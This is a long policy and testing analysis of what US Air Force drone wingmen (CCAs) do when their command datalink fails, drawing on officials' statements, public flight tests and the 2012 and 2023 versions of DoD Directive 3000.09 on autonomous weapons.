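Neither the US Air Force nor the two companies building its CCAs appear to have said publicly what the aircraft will do when the link fails. No published account of a CCA flight seems to describe testers deliberately cutting the link. The public evidence consists of a few remarks by officials, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and a growing number of flights in which the link apparently worked.

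### What officials have said

In September 2022, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said the program would be classified, calling it "a black program" (Breaking Defense, 2022). The Air Force has a good reason to keep any lost-link rule secret, because an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it. It may therefore have a rule that it hasn't made public.

General Mark Kelly, who then led Air Combat Command, said that "autonomy, authority and resilient comms" were the first three things to raise with manufacturers, according to The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan For Teaming Fighter Pilots*. He warned that even an expensive CCA able to enter heavily defended airspace would need communications that worked there, or the pilot might not get home.

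The most direct statements come from a 2023 event covered in DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for 'tethered' and 'untethered' CCA drone operations*. Major General Evan Dertien, then commander of the Air Force Test Center, asked whether the software should respond to an "unexpected break" in communications by sending the aircraft back to base or by positioning it to regain the connection. Testers were still working on this, and their first priority was safety, with more capability to follow.

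The Air Force expected jamming to cut the human out at times in combat. Jobe, the Air Combat Command general from the 2022 briefing, said at the same event that it had prepared for this through mission planning, rules of engagement and autonomy, so that the aircraft "can still be effective in the fight." That is hard to reconcile with a rule that sends every wingman straight home. But it is unclear from his statement what the wingman would do instead, since either a radar patrol with locked missiles or a missile shot could count as effective.

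The two generals may have been talking about different situations. Dertien was talking about experimental drones that fly over the United States, where a stray aircraft endangers the public. At a September 2023 panel, Thomas Lawhead, then a senior Air Force planner, said the service also had to convince the FAA that a CCA would not "go rogue and go off someplace", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Vectors ASC23 Transcript* (2023). A CCA might therefore fly home after losing its link on a test range but continue its task in a war. If so, even a public test of a lost link would reveal little about what the aircraft would do in a war.

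Brigadier General Dale White, who oversaw the purchase of the aircraft, said at the 2023 event that flexibility had to come from mission planning and that the aircraft's design must not limit it. He was discussing how close CCAs would fly to crewed fighters, but the same approach would let planners load a different lost-link behavior for each mission. All these remarks are at least three years old, and the Air Force may since have settled questions that were open then.

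### The public tests

The table lists the main tests. "Not mentioned" means the public accounts describe no loss of link, deliberate or accidental. Engineers may have tested a lost link without announcing it.

| Date | Aircraft | Controller | Task | Weapon | Loss of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2024 | Four small Anduril drones | One technician | Patrol and intercept | Simulated missile | Not part of the demonstration |
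| October 31, 2025 | YFQ-44A | Onboard software, supervised from the ground | First flight | None | Not mentioned |
| December 2025 | MQ-28 | Operator in an E-7A radar plane | Intercept, together with a crewed F/A-18F | AIM-120 fired at a target drone | Not mentioned |
| December 11, 2025 | Two Navy BQM-177As | Virtual F/A-18 | Defend patrol areas | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
| February 24, 2026 | YFQ-44A | Not stated | The same tests with two mission programs | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
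| April 2026 | YFQ-44A | Air Force operators with a laptop | Flights from a simulated forward base at Edwards | Inert AIM-120s | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | Human operator, location not stated | Missile test over the Mojave Desert | AIM-120 fired at a digital target | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | Not stated | Flights from Creech with crewed fighters | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
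| Early October 2026 | YFQ-44A | F-22 pilot | Simulated combat tasks | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
| October 26, 2026 | Several CCAs | Not stated | Formation flying and tactics beyond visual range | None mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anduril paid for journalists to travel to the 2024 demonstration at an airfield in West Texas. Four small jets stood in for the Fury, and the company simulated their sensors. A technician controlled all four with voice and keyboard commands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* reports that the software requested permission twice, first to intercept a simulated enemy and then to engage it after the enemy entered a no-fly zone. Planners had set the patrol boundary and required the drones to request permission before engaging.

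Anduril did not explain what happens if nobody answers such a request. The software might wait indefinitely, stop waiting after a set time, or use permission stored in the mission plan. A demonstration where the technician always replies would not show which of these it does.

The demonstration was part of Hyperion, a test campaign with more than 200 live flights and 40,000 simulations. Anduril did not say how many of these involved a lost link. In September 2024, Diem Salmon, an Anduril vice president, acknowledged that "Perfect GPS and perfect comms is not reality" and said the company would stress-test both much more as the software matured.

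When the YFQ-44A first flew a year later, Anduril emphasized that nobody was flying it remotely with a stick and throttle. Flying without a remote pilot does not show which task the aircraft would select if it stopped receiving orders.

The Navy's December 2025 demonstration had a similar limitation. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes two BQM-177As, jets normally used as aerial targets, flying over the Point Mugu range in California with Shield AI's Hivemind software. A virtual F/A-18 assigned them patrol areas to defend, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. A Navy official said it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's visual range. But an aircraft that is out of sight can still be in radio contact, and the Navy did not report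 cutting the link.

The known failure on the Valkyrie flight of December 2020 was in the drone's gateway payload, not its command link. Shephard's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI* reports that the drone flew on with the fighters after "connectivity was lost", but this does not show that it can operate without a command link.

### What "contested" meant at Edwards and Creech

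Military writers often call an environment "contested" when an enemy can interfere with operations there, for example by jamming or by missile attacks on runways or fuel supplies. In the CCA exercises, the word referred mainly to basing and logistics.

In April 2026, the U.S. Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which develops ways of using CCAs, flew a YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* gives the goal as refining "core operational and logistical procedures" for deploying and sustaining the aircraft in a contested environment. Operators practiced working without the facilities of a large base. The War Zone's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* reports that they used a rugged laptop to load the aircraft's mission plans, start its taxiing and takeoff, assign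 it tasks in flight and collect its data afterward.

The exercise did show that ordinary operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, could load a mission plan, which is one place lost-link instructions might be stored. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages fighter and CCA purchases, used the occasion to argue that an 85 percent solution now is better than a perfect one that never arrives. His argument is persuasive if the missing 15 percent is range or sensor quality, but less so if it includes what an armed aircraft does after losing its link.

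The July exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada added crewed fighters. According to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials*, the purpose was again to practice operating from smaller, dispersed sites and develop basic tactics. The Air Force called the setting "a realistic operational environment" but did not mention jamming.

In August, five companies brought portable command stations for CCAs to a base in Ohio. Air Force Materiel Command describes trials under simulated austere conditions of how easily crews could move the stations and how readily the software could be changed. More stations could give an isolated wingman more possible controllers, provided at least one could reach it by radio.

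### The missile shots

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a digital target, one that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the tests that preceded the shot. Engineers first measured how the aircraft handled while carrying inert missiles. They then checked the data link between the aircraft and its weapon, and used a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

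That data link is separate from the one between a pilot and a wingman. Testing it shows that the aircraft and its missile can exchange information, but not how the aircraft behaves after losing contact with its controller. The Air Force says a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon, so the operator was presumably in contact during the shot.

Gen. White said such tests showed that CCAs could carry out the launch sequence, from the pilot's order to the launch itself, "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". He did not say whether the sequence would stop if the link failed partway through. Digital targets also leave out much of the identification problem, because a digital target will be a friendly jet only if the testers design it that way.

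Boeing, which builds the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, said that one of the drones shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile at Australia's Woomera range in December 2025. An operator aboard an E-7A radar plane had custody of the MQ-28, and a crewed F/A-18F supplied targeting data from its own sensors. The MQ-28 moved into position, received permission from the E-7A and fired.

This was a more complete test of an intercept than the American shot, but it relied more visibly on communications. The three aircraft shared target information, with one supplying the targeting data and another giving permission for the attack. Jamming either connection at the right moment would have shown whether the MQ-28 stopped the attack, kept tracking the target by itself or went home, but Boeing did not describe such a test.

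### Other countries

In November 2025, the Turkish drone maker Baykar announced that its uncrewed Kızılelma jet had used its own radar and a Turkish missile to shoot down a jet-powered target. An aircraft with its own radar depends less on others for target information. Baykar did not publish the instructions that determine whether the Kızılelma may attack without a link.

In the most relevant European flights, in May and June 2025, Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing let an AI program fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, with a safety pilot on board. The pilot could intervene without a datalink, so the flights tested the program's tactics but not how it would act when cut off from human control. China displayed several uncrewed jets at a military parade in September 2025, but a parade can't show how their software works. None of these countries appears to have disclosed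 how its wingmen behave after losing a link.

### Two mission programs on one aircraft

The YFQ-44A switched from one mission program to another in flight on February 24, 2026. Shield AI's Hivemind completed a series of tests, and Anduril's Lattice then repeated them. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, the commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, as calling mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

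The U.S. Air Force's common software standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), made this possible. The Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes flight tests of A-GRA on both prototypes but does not mention a shared lost-link plan.

Mission programs that connect to the aircraft through the same standard can still respond differently to a lost link. If the aircraft reports that no heartbeat signal has arrived for 10 seconds, one program might circle and listen while another turns back toward the fighter, and both could comply fully with the standard. The Air Force could still require identical behavior, but the result would depend on which software layer engineers put the rule in. The table's answers are inferences from how the two layers divide their work.

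| Where the rule is stored | Is it the same for every mission program? | Is it the same on the FQ-42 and FQ-44? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight software | Yes, if it can override the mission software | Only if both builders use the same rule |
| Mission software | Only if the Air Force requires it | Probably, if both run the same program |
| Mission plan | Yes, if every program interprets the plan the same way | Yes, under the same condition |

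A rule in the flight software would be the safest choice for simple actions such as going home when fuel runs low. It would work less well for a contract like the southern wingman's, which includes the mission tasks of finding a relay and moving to a different patrol.

With two types of aircraft and three funded software suppliers, the Air Force already has six combinations to check. If all six companies on the software contract supplied programs, there would be 12. Switching programs in flight could also cause an error. For example, if Hivemind had counted eight seconds without a signal when Lattice took over, Lattice might restart the count at zero and delay the aircraft's response to the lost link.

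The February flight also suggests a good way to look for such differences. Testers could cut the link at the same points while each program repeats the same tasks, then compare what the aircraft does. This would provide direct evidence about A-GRA, which the published demonstrations do not.

### Combat beyond visual range

AI programs now routinely fly mock dogfights between fighters within sight of each other, and combat beyond visual range is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Long-range combat is closer to a CCA's job, and losing the link is a bigger problem there because the aircraft may depend on others to find and identify its target. In a dogfight, it can follow its opponent with its own sensors.

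DARPA is preparing for operation without a link through its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that AI software was controlling an F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of several the Air Force modified under the VENOM project, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. An earlier AI testbed, the X-62A, lacked many of a fighter's sensors. Dertien said in 2023 that the VENOM jets would have radar and electronic warning equipment, so that the software could react to what those sensors detect.

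Tests of AI-controlled F-16s should expand from single jets to several aircraft working together over the next 12 to 24 months, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the DARPA program manager, warned that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

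These jets would be useful for studying lost links because testers could cut the AI program off from all outside information and let it carry on, with the pilot ready to take over. DARPA has not announced such a test, although its CODE trials did cut communications with much slower drones.

### How testers could check the behavior

Simulation is the only practical way to test every moment at which a link might fail. Starting each of 10 kinds of interruption, such as total loss, one-way failure or intermittent jamming, at every second of a 60-minute mission would take 36,000 runs. That is almost as many as the 40,000 simulations Anduril had reported for its whole campaign, and the 36,000 runs would cover only one mission with one version of the software.

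If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If 200 flights had each included a lost link and gone perfectly, that limit would be 1.5 percent. For 40,000 perfect simulations, it would be 0.0075 percent, or about one failure in 13,000. Testers would need about 3,000 perfect trials, 15 times the 200 flights, to show that fewer than one lost link in 1,000 leads to a wrong action.

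The simulation figure depends on the simulator's accuracy, because an error in its model of jamming would affect all 40,000 runs in the same way. Spencer Fishman, an engineering director at Anduril, told the journalists in Texas, "Don't just trust the model," and described deliberately changing its assumptions. Anduril had also varied the attacks, using from one to 10 threats and about 100 approach paths. Testers could vary the timing and form of the jamming in the same way.

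Real flights can reveal errors that simulation misses because the simulator and the software share them. The easiest test is to switch off the controller's transmitter while keeping a separate safety link available in case the aircraft heads out of the test range. This checks the timer and the behavior that follows. Real jamming is a harder test because the receiver has to work under strong interference and the aircraft may lose its satellite and relay links at the same time. Cutting the link would be most informative just after the pilot changes an order and between permission to fire and the launch.

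A separate program can enforce limits even when the mission software makes a mistake, as the safety filter in Hobbs and colleagues' design does. David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft company, told the September 2023 panel about a similar "validator" that rejects unsafe commands, such as an order to fly upside down, before they reach the autopilot. General Atomics had used it on the MQ-20 Avenger with programs from about half a dozen outside companies, and Alexander said it removed the need for months of failure testing each time.

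The validator works well for limits that engineers can state exactly, such as a boundary or a minimum fuel level. It can't determine whether a patrol still makes sense or whether an unidentified aircraft is friendly. It needs thorough testing because every mission program depends on it. Its boundary check also fails if an enemy spoofs the aircraft's position.

Each mission's plan needs checking too. Before takeoff, the pilot and planners could run it through a simulator, cut the link at several points and watch where each wingman goes. They might find that a wingman's route back crosses the fighter's altitude or that two wingmen choose the same holding point. Penney's proposal for comm-out contracts called for rehearsal tools, but the published accounts of the Edwards exercise mention only loading the plans.

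Frequent software changes would make all of this testing harder. In the 2022 U.S. Air Force briefing, Jobe wondered whether a squadron would need its own programmer and data scientist to improve the aircraft's behavior between the first flight of the morning and the first flight of the night. Major General Heather Pringle, then head of the Air Force Research Laboratory, hoped to write code in the morning and fly it in the afternoon. A squadron could repeat thousands of simulations in that time, but not hundreds of flights, so it would need a clear rule on which changes require new flight tests.

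After a flight, pilots need to find out why the wingman acted as it did. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has given the Experimental Operations Unit a prototype AI debriefing tool called ARCADE. It analyzes mission information and flight data so that pilots can question it as if it were the CCA's pilot. Its developers acknowledge that such tools can give made-up answers and that, when the tools are based on commercial language models, their wording does not match how Air Force pilots speak.

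Investigators would have to check ARCADE's explanation of a period without a link against the wingman's own log, because the fighter would have received no reports during that time. The log would need to show when the timer expired, which rule the software applied and what it had detected. If the wingman never came back, the log would be lost unless the wingman had already sent a copy to another aircraft.

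## May a wingman fire while it is out of contact?

US policy does not forbid a wingman to fire after it loses its link. It may attack a target that an operator selected before the link was lost. Senior Pentagon officials must normally first approve any wingman designed to choose targets by itself. The Air Force has promised stricter limits for its CCAs, but has not explained how they apply when the link is down.

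The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, such as a wingman that carries only cameras.

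### What happened to the lost-communications clause

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to plan for degraded or lost communications. If either happened, the system must not select and engage any target that "an authorized human operator" had not already selected. The rule therefore applied when the link was slow or intermittent as well as when it was lost completely.

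A weapon that complied with the clause could go through the ordinary approval process for new equipment. One that did not could still be developed and fielded, but three senior officials had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

The clause is missing from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is still the latest public version. The table compares the provisions that matter most for a wingman.

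| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No separate clause, but jamming and degraded communications count as causes of "failure" |
| Exemption for semi-autonomous weapons | Available if the weapon meets the lost-communications clause | Available only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously |
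| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to those limits | Stop, or seek more input from a human operator | Stop, or obtain more input from an operator |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised defense of manned installations and platforms | The same, plus supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles |
| Person responsible | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
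| Urgent waiver of the senior review | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no stated exception |

The last row matters less than it seems, because another paragraph of the 2023 text separately requires the military services to conduct legal reviews.

The Pentagon presented the rewrite as modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, said the directive's core "remains unchanged". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported.

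That description is mostly right for the lost-link case. Suppose a wingman needs the pilot to select each target while the link works but selects its own once the link drops. Under the 2012 text, this wingman would have broken the lost-communications clause and needed senior approval. Under the 2023 text, it also needs senior approval because it has an autonomous mode, even if it rarely uses that mode.

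The versions differ more when the software does something nobody intended. The 2012 clause set a specific design requirement that testers could check by cutting the link and watching whether the aircraft selected a new target. The 2023 text instead requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and testers to consider what an enemy might do. The glossary adds that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Testers can still run the same test, but the directive no longer specifies the result a semi-autonomous wingman must achieve.

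The 2023 definitions also leave some room for argument. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. Mission software that could choose targets, but that planners have set to wait for the pilot, arguably fits both definitions. The exemption depends on intention, so software set this way would probably qualify for it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update.

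If a wingman's category depends on a setting, a mission planner could change the category by changing the setting. The directive guards against this by making the regional and functional commanders who run US operations responsible for keeping weapons within their approved use. Without senior approval, they may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. A squadron whose wingmen the Pentagon had treated as semi-autonomous would therefore need that approval before loading a plan that let the aircraft choose targets after losing the link.

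### Five possible shots

In the running example, the southern wingman lost its link before the pilot had selected the unidentified aircraft, so neither version of the directive would let a semi-autonomous wingman fire at that aircraft. The five cases below change the facts of the example. The Pentagon has not published its own classifications for a CCA, so the ones here come from applying the 2023 text. They assume the wingman has no other autonomous mode.

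| Target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft the pilot selected before the link dropped | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Any of four aircraft in a flight the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Any aircraft of a given type inside a box | Autonomous | Yes |
| An aircraft attacking the wingman, which nobody selected | Autonomous | Yes, unless the exemption for supervised defense applies |
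| A selected aircraft, with the missile already in flight | Semi-autonomous | No |

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon track its target and choose when to fire, as long as an operator keeps control over the choice of target. If a pilot selected an aircraft at 14:20 and lost the link at 14:21, the wingman could therefore still fire at that aircraft at 14:22.

The wingman must still be tracking the same aircraft. Suppose its radar loses the target and, 30 seconds later, finds an aircraft 6 km from where the target was last seen. A jet flying at 250 meters a second could have covered 7.5 km in that time, so this may be the target, but it may also be a different aircraft. If the wingman fires and hits the wrong one, the directive would class that as an unintended engagement.

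The pilot's selection also needs an expiry time and a boundary. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or get more input from an operator. A wingman without a link can't get more input, so it has to stop.

Under the directive, an operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The wingman can then decide which member of the group to attack first.

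This works as long as the wingman can still recognize the group. Suppose the pilot selects a flight of four, and a fifth aircraft, a friendly one, passes through it after the link drops. If the wingman can't tell the five apart and fires at two of them at random, there is a 40 percent chance that it fires at the friendly one. Planners could require the wingman to hold fire whenever the number of aircraft changes or it loses track of one. The directive does not prescribe this rule, but the rule follows from the requirement that the operator select the group.

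**Any aircraft of one type.** Here the pilot or a planner draws a box on the map and allows the wingman to attack any aircraft of one enemy model inside it. The directive states that a type of aircraft is not a specific target group. The wingman would therefore be choosing its own targets and would need senior review, however small the box.

The directive accepts a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if tactics make it likely that the missile's sensor will see only targets an operator has already selected. A wingman in the box is less likely to meet that condition, because a missile searches for seconds, while the wingman could patrol long enough for aircraft that nobody had seen to fly in.

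If a wingman shoots back at an aircraft that is attacking it, that is also autonomous, because no person selected that aircraft as a target. Only this case might qualify for the exemption for supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles.

The wingman can turn away instead of firing a missile. It could also jam the attacker's radar, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, even if they are unsupervised. Since there is no pilot on board, planners might reasonably decide that losing a wingman is better than risking a shot at a friendly jet that has approached it by mistake.

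If the pilot selected the target and the link drops after launch, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive includes "fire and forget" weapons and guidance in the last stage of an attack in that category.

A rule that locks the wingman's weapons on lost link would not stop a missile already in flight. It might do harm if it also stopped the wingman from sending the missile updates on the target's position. The missile could then fly to an outdated position, switch on its own radar and find a different aircraft. A safer rule would probably lock the remaining missiles but let the wingman keep guiding the one in flight.

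### What the senior review involves

The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the acquisition chief replaces the research chief. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and makes the weapon stop or get more input if it can't keep to its limits. Before fielding, they also need results from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions.

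Officials must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment change so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The same applies if the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. Wingmen may use mission software from competing companies, so if the Pentagon approved an autonomous lost-link mode in one company's program, another company's program might need its own approval.

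There is little public evidence of how strict the review is in practice. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not comment on how the review applied to any particular weapon. It is therefore not publicly known whether any CCA has gone through the review.

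The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notifying lawmakers of waivers under the directive, but notification does not replace the checks that a waiver removes.

### Who supervises a wingman that nobody can reach?

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. It covers "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons that engage materiel, meaning military equipment, to protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operational deployment. An incoming missile clearly counts as materiel, but it is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter does. The directive leaves the definition of materiel to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

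Supervision is a bigger problem. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The same glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read together, these definitions mean that operators must be able to stop the weapon even when an enemy is jamming it, so a wingman that no controller can reach does not qualify as operator-supervised.

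On a looser reading, a wingman built for supervision might still meet the definition during a brief interruption, because the definition concerns how engineers designed the weapon. This reading is plausible for a system with several independent links, if one is likely to keep working. It is much less plausible for a mode that planners intend the wingman to use after every link has failed.

Limits built into the software do not meet the definition's requirement that operators be able to intervene, though designers could also argue that such limits can replace operator intervention. For example, the wingman might fire one missile at an attacker and then lock the rest. That would limit the damage, but operators still could not intervene.

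A one-way link is not enough either, because the pilot may need the wingman's reports to know that an attack has started and must be able to send orders to stop it. With only the reports, the pilot might watch the wingman attack a friendly jet and be unable to stop it.

The safest conclusion is that the exemption applies while a controller can see what the wingman is doing and stop it. To stay exempt, the self-defense mode would have to shut down when the datalink fails. If planners want the mode to keep working without the link, the wingman should go through senior review.

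### What the Air Force has promised

When the U.S. Air Force announced the AIM-120 test in 2026, it called human oversight a foundational principle of the program and said "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It said that only a human operator decides to release a weapon and that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times."

This can be consistent with General White's remark in the same announcement that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", although the two statements seem to conflict. It depends on what the pilot has to decide and when.

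They fit together most easily if the pilot orders each shot over a working link. "Autonomously" then refers only to the steps after the order, such as preparing the missile, moving into position and firing. If the link fails before the order, the wingman doesn't fire, and locking its missiles whenever the link is lost would be a natural way to guarantee this. If the link fails after the order but before the wingman fires, engineers still have to decide whether it should continue.

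The statements can also be consistent if the pilot decides in advance. The pilot selects a target and sets limits on time, place and range, and the wingman fires when those conditions are met, with or without a link. Because a person has chosen the target and authorized the release, the directive would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous. But the pilot could not cancel the shot after the link dropped, which fits poorly with a promise of control at all times.

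Under a third reading, the pilot could define parameters as broad as "any aircraft of this type in this box". That is very hard to reconcile with the promise, because a weapon given such parameters would count as autonomous under the directive.

"At all times" is hard to interpret because no operator can control a wingman whose receiver is jammed, and the Air Force expects jamming to sometimes cut pilots off from their wingmen. The phrase might mean that an operator remains responsible for the aircraft throughout the flight, or that the aircraft may use weapons only while an operator has control. Under the second meaning, its weapons would in effect be locked whenever the link was lost.

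The Air Force has promised in writing that a human will decide on every weapon release, and it describes the future fleet as "semi-autonomous systems". It has not documented a weapons lock, an expiry time for the pilot's approval or any other rule for firing after the link is lost. We can therefore only infer that the weapons are locked while the link is down, although the inference is strong if the promise means what most readers would take it to mean.

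The promise is also easier to change than the directive, because it was made in a press release about a test and the directive would let the Air Force seek approval for an autonomous mode later. Under the invented contract, the southern wingman locks its missiles after 10 seconds without a heartbeat signal, which is stricter than the directive requires.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

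Officials disagree about whether US policy requires a human in the loop for every attack, though many people assume it does. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official who said that Directive 3000.09 always keeps a human operator in the loop.

Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, argued the opposite in a 2025 article for War on the Rocks. The rules require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that doesn't require them to approve every shot. According to Horowitz, people misunderstood the 2012 version. Advocacy groups seemed to think that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

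The text of the 2023 policy supports Horowitz. It has no general requirement for a human in the loop, and setting up a review for autonomous weapons would make no sense if the policy banned them all. Lauren Kahn similarly wrote in Lawfare in 2023 that the directive determines which weapons need extra scrutiny and neither bans nor permits any particular type.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticized the new directive in February 2023. It considers the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak and wants binding rules that require meaningful human control over the use of force. A wingman's commander can exercise judgment before takeoff by choosing the targets, the area and the time limit, but control suggests that somebody can still change the outcome afterward, which nobody can do once the link is gone.

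An older criticism is that some weapons avoid the senior review altogether. Gubrud (2015) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the directive gave a green light to anything the Pentagon could classify as semi-autonomous, including weapons meant to kill people. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association also used the phrase "green light" about the 2023 review process. Breaking Defense reported his view that the new version might look like more regulation but was meant to encourage commanders and project managers by making clear which criteria they had to satisfy.

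Defenders of the directive reply that a clear process is better than a vague one that officials mistake for a ban. Horowitz also points to the war in Ukraine, where jamming has made AI-enabled weapons necessary. That is a good argument against requiring a live link for every attack, at least in the first two cases, where a person has already selected the target.

The critics are right that much depends on the word "appropriate", which has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Two officials could read the same sentence and disagree about whether judgment exercised 20 minutes before a shot is enough.

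### The revision due in 2026

The policy may already be changing. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No updated version appears to be public as of early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it.

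The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires that military AI be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a wingman that has lost all its links. The new directive could resolve this problem by treating preset limits as a form of control, or by restricting what an armed aircraft may do while out of contact.

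Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was long enough. In a letter about the update, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting US troops, and warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded in haste.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, which would help investigators reconstruct a shot fired while the aircraft was out of contact.

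The Pentagon's interpretation of those requirements would determine whether an armed wingman could comply while jammed. If the operator only needs a way to intervene when the link works, the bill would change little. If the operator must always be able to intervene, the wingman would have to keep its weapons locked whenever the link was down. The bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that such weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

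The House version would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials should treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under the directive's current text, a wingman counts as semi-autonomous if a pilot selects its target, even from a list that software has drawn up. If software also wrote the mission plan, it could set the areas and time limits that apply once the wingman is out of contact, and the pilot might approve them without examining each one.

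## Does the pilot's authority survive the loss of the link?

Part of the pilot's authority survives. "Authority" can mean having given the order, being able to change it, knowing what is happening, or answering for the result, and a pilot with a working datalink has all four. After the link is lost, the pilot is still the person who gave the order and may still have to answer for the result, but can no longer change the order and soon knows little about how the wingman is carrying it out.

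US Marine Corps doctrine, as CSIS summarizes it, distinguishes command, which covers making decisions and directing others, from control, which depends on a continuous flow of information about what is happening. By these definitions, a pilot whose link is jammed can keep command of a wingman while losing control of it.

The table applies the four meanings to the southern wingman. In the running example, the pilot had not selected the unidentified aircraft, so the wingman has no approved shot. In the right-hand column, the pilot had instead identified the aircraft as hostile and approved one missile just before the link dropped, and the plan gives the wingman two minutes to fire.

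| Meaning of authority | Sensor patrol with missiles locked | Approved missile shot |
|---|---|---|
| Having given the order | Survives until the patrol's time limit | Survives until the approval expires |
| Being able to change it | Lost until the wingman regains contact | Lost, even if the pilot learns that the target is an airliner |
| Knowing what is happening | The pilot can estimate the wingman's position from the plan | The pilot may not know whether the wingman has fired |
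| Answering for the result | Survives, usually for wasted fuel or a lost aircraft | Survives, possibly for deaths |

The two middle rows differ when the link works in only one direction. If only the wingman's reports get through, the pilot knows what is happening but can't change it. If jamming blocks only the reports, the pilot could cancel the shot but might not know there was a reason to.

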